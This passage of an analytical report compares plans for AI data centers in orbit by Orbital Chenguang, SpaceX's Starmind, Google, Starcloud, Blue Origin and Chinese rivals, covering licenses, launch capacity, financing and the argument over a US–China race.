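| Orbital Chenguang | One test satellite, 6 kW at peak | None announced | Buys Chinese launches | About $52 million from share sales (estimate); up to $8.4 billion of possible credit | 200 kW by the end of 2027; gigawatt scale by 2035 |
| SpaceX, Starmind | None | Up to 1 million satellites, with conditions | Its own Falcon 9 and Starship | About $74 billion expected from its listing, for the whole company | Tests in late 2027; first deployment from 2028 |
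| Google, Suncatcher | One test satellite with four AI chips | None | Buys launches | Its parent company's cash | Two more satellites in 2027 |
| Starcloud | One 60 kg test satellite | Applied for 88,000 satellites | Buys launches from SpaceX | $250 million funding round in 2026 | 8 kW satellite in January 2027; 200 kW satellite in 2028 |
| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | None | Applied for up to 51,600 satellites | Its own New Glenn | Mostly Bezos's fortune | After its TeraWave network, due to start launching in late 2027 |

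Chenguang-1 has a small lead in computing power. Its 25 POPS with 4-bit numbers would be perhaps 12.5 with 8-bit numbers. The four chips on Google's satellite total about 7 POPS at 8 bits, though Google runs only one at a time, and Starcloud's single Nvidia H100 reaches about 2.

### SpaceX's license for a million satellites

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, to approve Starmind. In a notice, the FCC (2026) quotes SpaceX calling the system a "first step" toward a civilization that can harness all of the Sun's power.

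Three days after applying, SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Milbank's *Space Business Review* (2026) lists the terms as undisclosed. The merger gave SpaceX Colossus 2, the largest AI data center on the ground, and an AI developer that needs enormous amounts of computing power. Orbital Chenguang has no comparable customer within its own group.

The FCC approved part of SpaceX's application on 25 November and deferred the rest. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the order allows orbits between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, while SpaceX had asked for up to 2,000. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. Orbital Chenguang also wants to finish its gigawatt stations in 2035. The 100,000 Starmind satellites SpaceX would need by then are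 about nine times the total number of satellites it has in orbit today.

The license gives SpaceX very little radio spectrum. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, the satellites will communicate mainly by laser and may use the two licensed radio bands only for backup and emergency control. SpaceX cannot claim protection from other operators' interference and must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference.

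The conditions on debris could restrict SpaceX much more. Canales (2026) reports in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* that the FCC accepted the company's debris plan only for altitudes below 600 kilometers, although nearly all the satellites would fly higher. SpaceX will presumably need another approval before building most of the constellation. The FCC also put off deciding whether SpaceX may leave dead satellites in high orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite operator that opposed the application.

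Amazon's satellite unit and the American Astronomical Society also objected, and the FCC denied all three petitions. It ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, according to Smith (2026) in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The society said it was "disheartened and dismayed". The FCC also declined to judge whether data centers in orbit could cover their costs, so its approval is not evidence that they can.

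SpaceX's license resembles Orbital Chenguang's credit lines in that each sets a maximum that the company does not have to reach. SpaceX did not have to post a bond that it would lose if it failed to launch. A company that misses an FCC deadline normally loses the right to launch its remaining satellites but owes nothing for them.

### SpaceX's satellite and rockets

SpaceX unveiled its first orbital data center design, AI1, on 8 June, four days before its shares began trading. Musk said it was "much simpler than a Starlink satellite", according to PitchBook's *Countdown to launch* (2026). Its electronics may well be simpler, since it does not have to serve thousands of internet customers by radio. But the Starmind satellites would measure 70 to 75 meters, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026). That is about two-thirds the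 length of the International Space Station, and each would have to unfold without help.

SpaceX has told investors that it wants to launch its first computing tests by late 2027, according to *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI computing tests* (2026). In its stock market filing, it gives "as early as 2028" for deployment. Both dates are years ahead of the FCC's first deadline, though SpaceX has often missed the dates Musk has set.

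Starship is the main reason to take SpaceX's plan seriously. The company eventually wants to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, which it says would require thousands of launches a year. By Canales's count, American authorities have so far approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. If each carried 100 tonnes and Musk's figure of 100 watts per kilogram held, SpaceX could add about 1.5 gigawatts a year.

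That is only about one-seventieth of the company's goal, but it would still equal more than one of Orbital Chenguang's planned stations every year. Those flights could carry 14,500 tonnes, 43 times the mass that all of China's rockets launched in 2025. The calculation assumes that Starship is reliable, but the rocket had reached orbit only twice by the end of November.

SpaceX is relying on computing on the ground in the meantime. Musk has said it could add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity there in 2027, EconoTimes reports. The tests in orbit that year will be tiny by comparison.

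### Google, Starcloud and Blue Origin

Google has been the most cautious of the four. It still treats Suncatcher as research, and even the project's leader, Travis Beals, does not expect data centers in orbit to be cheaper than those on Earth within five years.

Starcloud is the closest American equivalent to Orbital Chenguang. Both are young companies that have flown one satellite and buy their launches. Starcloud's next satellite will weigh 450 kilograms and supply about 8 kilowatts, according to *Starcloud has ordered Starlink lasers for a network of orbital data centers*. That is about 18 watts per kilogram, close to Chenguang-1's 15, so neither startup is clearly ahead in making its hardware lighter. Starcloud plans to run paid cloud work on this satellite, while Orbital Chenguang has so far used its own mainly for tests.

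The next satellite, Starcloud-3, would be a much bigger step. It would weigh 3 tonnes and supply 200 kilowatts, as much as Orbital Chenguang's entire first constellation. That is 67 watts per kilogram, more than four times as much as Chenguang-1. Starcloud has to wait for Starship to launch it, which Philip Johnston, the company's head, thinks may be possible in mid-to-late 2028. Starcloud will depend on SpaceX, a much larger competitor, for both launches and laser terminals.

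The American Astronomical Society has filed comments on Starcloud's application too (AAS, 2026). The FCC has approved only Starmind and is still reviewing other companies' plans.

Blue Origin applied in March 2026 to launch up to 51,600 satellites for Project Sunrise. The satellites would send their data through TeraWave, a laser network that the company has yet to build. Blue Origin has an advantage in owning New Glenn, a large rocket with a reusable booster, but New Glenn flies rarely. Canales reported in November that the rocket's next launch for Amazon's internet constellation had slipped to January.

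### Orbital Chenguang among its Chinese rivals

Orbital Chenguang is not clearly the leading Chinese company either. ADA Space, which is listed in Hong Kong, already has about twice as much rated computing power in orbit. It can also add satellites one batch at a time, without first learning to dock them.

Zhongke Tiansuan, known in English as Comospace, has specialized in computers for use in orbit and had one working there years before Chenguang-1 launched. Its goal for 2030 would take about 10 megawatts, assuming a kilowatt for each graphics processor, which makes it far smaller than Orbital Chenguang's plan.

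The two companies could also become suppliers or partners. ADA Space has experience building satellites that work together, and Comospace has experience keeping ordinary chips running under radiation. Orbital Chenguang's high-voltage power system, radiator and close ties to the city of Beijing would be useful in a larger national project, even if another organization led it.

Of Orbital Chenguang's rivals, CASC, the state rocket maker, has the most similar ambition, and it could build and launch a station without hiring an outside company. If the national government eventually orders a very large system, CASC would be a more obvious main contractor than a startup.

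### What happens if the returns are late

American projects mostly use money that they do not have to repay. SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June, as w.media's *SpaceX IPO puts spotlight on Musk’s orbital data center plans* (2026) reported. Quartr's *Space Exploration Technologies (SPCX) Registration filing summary* gives expected net proceeds of $74.4 billion from the offering, nearly nine times Orbital Chenguang's credit lines. SpaceX did not reserve this money for Starmind and can also spend it on ground data centers, launch sites and other satellites.

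SpaceX's existing businesses give it a second source of money. It lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026). By the third quarter, its revenue had reached $14.6 billion, more than double the year before (Boucher, *SpaceX Q3 2026*, 2026). The AI business brought in $7.6 billion of that and helped SpaceX post its first operating profit as a public company (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026).

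Some of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from renting out computers on the ground. The AI company Anthropic alone agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, so seven months of that contract would bring in more than the $8.4 billion in credit that twelve Chinese banks have offered Orbital Chenguang.

With this income, SpaceX could probably pay for several years of delays to Starmind. Musk holds 85.1% of the votes, so other shareholders could not force the company to stop. But they could sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it harder for SpaceX to raise more money. The shares closed at $127.44 on the day of the FCC's approval, about 6% below the $135 the company used to estimate its proceeds.

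Venture investors are less patient. A venture fund usually has to pay back its own investors after about ten years, and the startups it owns tend to need new money every year or two. If Starship delayed Starcloud-3 by two years, Starcloud would probably have to raise money again before launching its main product.

Startups can fund such projects as long as investors are enthusiastic. Robitzski (2026) reported in a SpaceNews newsletter that Cowboy Space, a Californian company with no satellites in orbit, had raised $275 million at a valuation of $2 billion. It raised about five times what Orbital Chenguang appears to have raised this year, and its valuation is nearly twelve times Orbital Chenguang's in April. Those investors could stop paying just as quickly if one or two tests went badly.

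A few test satellites would be a small expense for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. But managers can close a research project whenever they lose interest. Alphabet shut down Loon, which provided internet access from balloons, in 2021 after nearly a decade of work. Bezos has been more persistent with Blue Origin, which he founded in 2000 and which first reached orbit in 2025.

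Bank loans are a poor fit for a project with late returns, because interest is due whether or not the satellites earn anything. Chinese state banks sometimes give a borrower much more time, though. In December 2022, banks agreed to let Zunyi Road and Bridge, a construction company owned by an indebted city in Guizhou province, repay 15.6 billion yuan over 20 years, with only interest due for the first ten. Orbital Chenguang, however, is not owned by a city.

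Beijing's city funds may be more willing to wait, since new jobs and suppliers benefit the city even if the shares do poorly. In January 2025 the national government also told public investment funds not to judge their managers on the failure of a single project. But the funds are small compared with the cost of a gigawatt station, and the city supports at least two other groups in the same field, so it could abandon one of them without giving up on computing in space.

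State contractors can keep working on a project longest once the national government has approved it. China approved its crewed space program in 1992 and completed the Tiangong station 30 years later. CASC did much of the work and did not need the station to make a profit. No private investor in China or the United States could plan on that timescale. Orbital Chenguang does not have this kind of state support, so a long delay would hurt it more than SpaceX, Google or CASC.

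### The argument over a race

Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, presented the Starmind approval as part of a contest between countries, saying that America was "leading the world into the era of super intelligence". Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) described an emerging competition with China. The title of the study in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' policy journal similarly calls computing in space a "strategic high ground".

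The US congressional commission on China is one source of the argument that early arrivals will claim the best orbits and frequencies. The argument is convincing for internet constellations, which need a lot of radio spectrum, but weaker for Starmind, because SpaceX's license covers only backup radio links without protection from interference.

Physical space could matter more. A hundred thousand satellites in a single orbit at 750 kilometers would be less than half a kilometer apart, so SpaceX would have to spread them over many altitudes and orbits. Some could end up near Orbital Chenguang's planned stations at 700 to 800 kilometers. A company that arrived later would have to steer around the satellites already there.

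Military users have a good reason to want computers in orbit. A satellite that analyzes its own sensor data can recognize a ship or a missile launch and send a warning within seconds, even over a slow link to the ground. But this work needs many modest computers on satellites with good sensors, so it is a much stronger reason to build something like the Three-Body constellation than a gigawatt station.

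When Musk announced the xAI merger, he argued that the world could not meet AI's demand for electricity on Earth alone. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) likewise justifies the constellation by "surging demand for AI computing capacity". The electricity argument is serious in parts of the United States with long waits for a grid connection, but it is harder to make in China, which is adding power much faster.

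Others doubt that the plans deserve this much attention. In February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called data centers in space "ridiculous" under present conditions and did not expect them to matter at scale this decade. Altman competes with Musk, so his opinion is not neutral. Canales expects Starmind to produce a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet.

The idea that companies talk about a race mainly to raise money is an inference from their behavior, and there is some evidence for it on both sides. PitchBook considered it unusual for SpaceX to unveil AI1 during the quiet period before a listing, when companies normally limit their publicity. SpaceX claims in its filing that it is the only company with a commercially viable way to build orbital computing at scale. In the filing's risk section, Reuters reported, SpaceX warns that the same business "may not achieve commercial viability".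 Such warnings are routine, but the first claim alone would give readers the wrong impression.

Orbital Chenguang announced its credit lines together with a share sale, and headlines featured the much larger credit figure. The FCC's approval of Starmind may also have contributed to the jump in Shanghai Shunhao's share price in late November, although the approval didn't make Chenguang-1's successor easier to build.

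The dates do not suggest that either country is simply copying the other. Orbital Chenguang dates from December 2024, and Beijing presented its ten-year plan two months before SpaceX applied for Starmind. Much of the fiercest competition is also within each country. Amazon and Viasat tried to stop SpaceX, while ADA Space, Comospace and CASC may compete with Orbital Chenguang for the same government support. Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, lists nine companies with orbital data center projects, five of them American.

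The strategic case is strongest for small systems that process data from other satellites. Fundraising better explains the gigawatt and million-satellite figures, but those figures could still influence governments. For example, supporters of a national constellation in China can now cite an American license for a million satellites to the experts working on the feasibility study.
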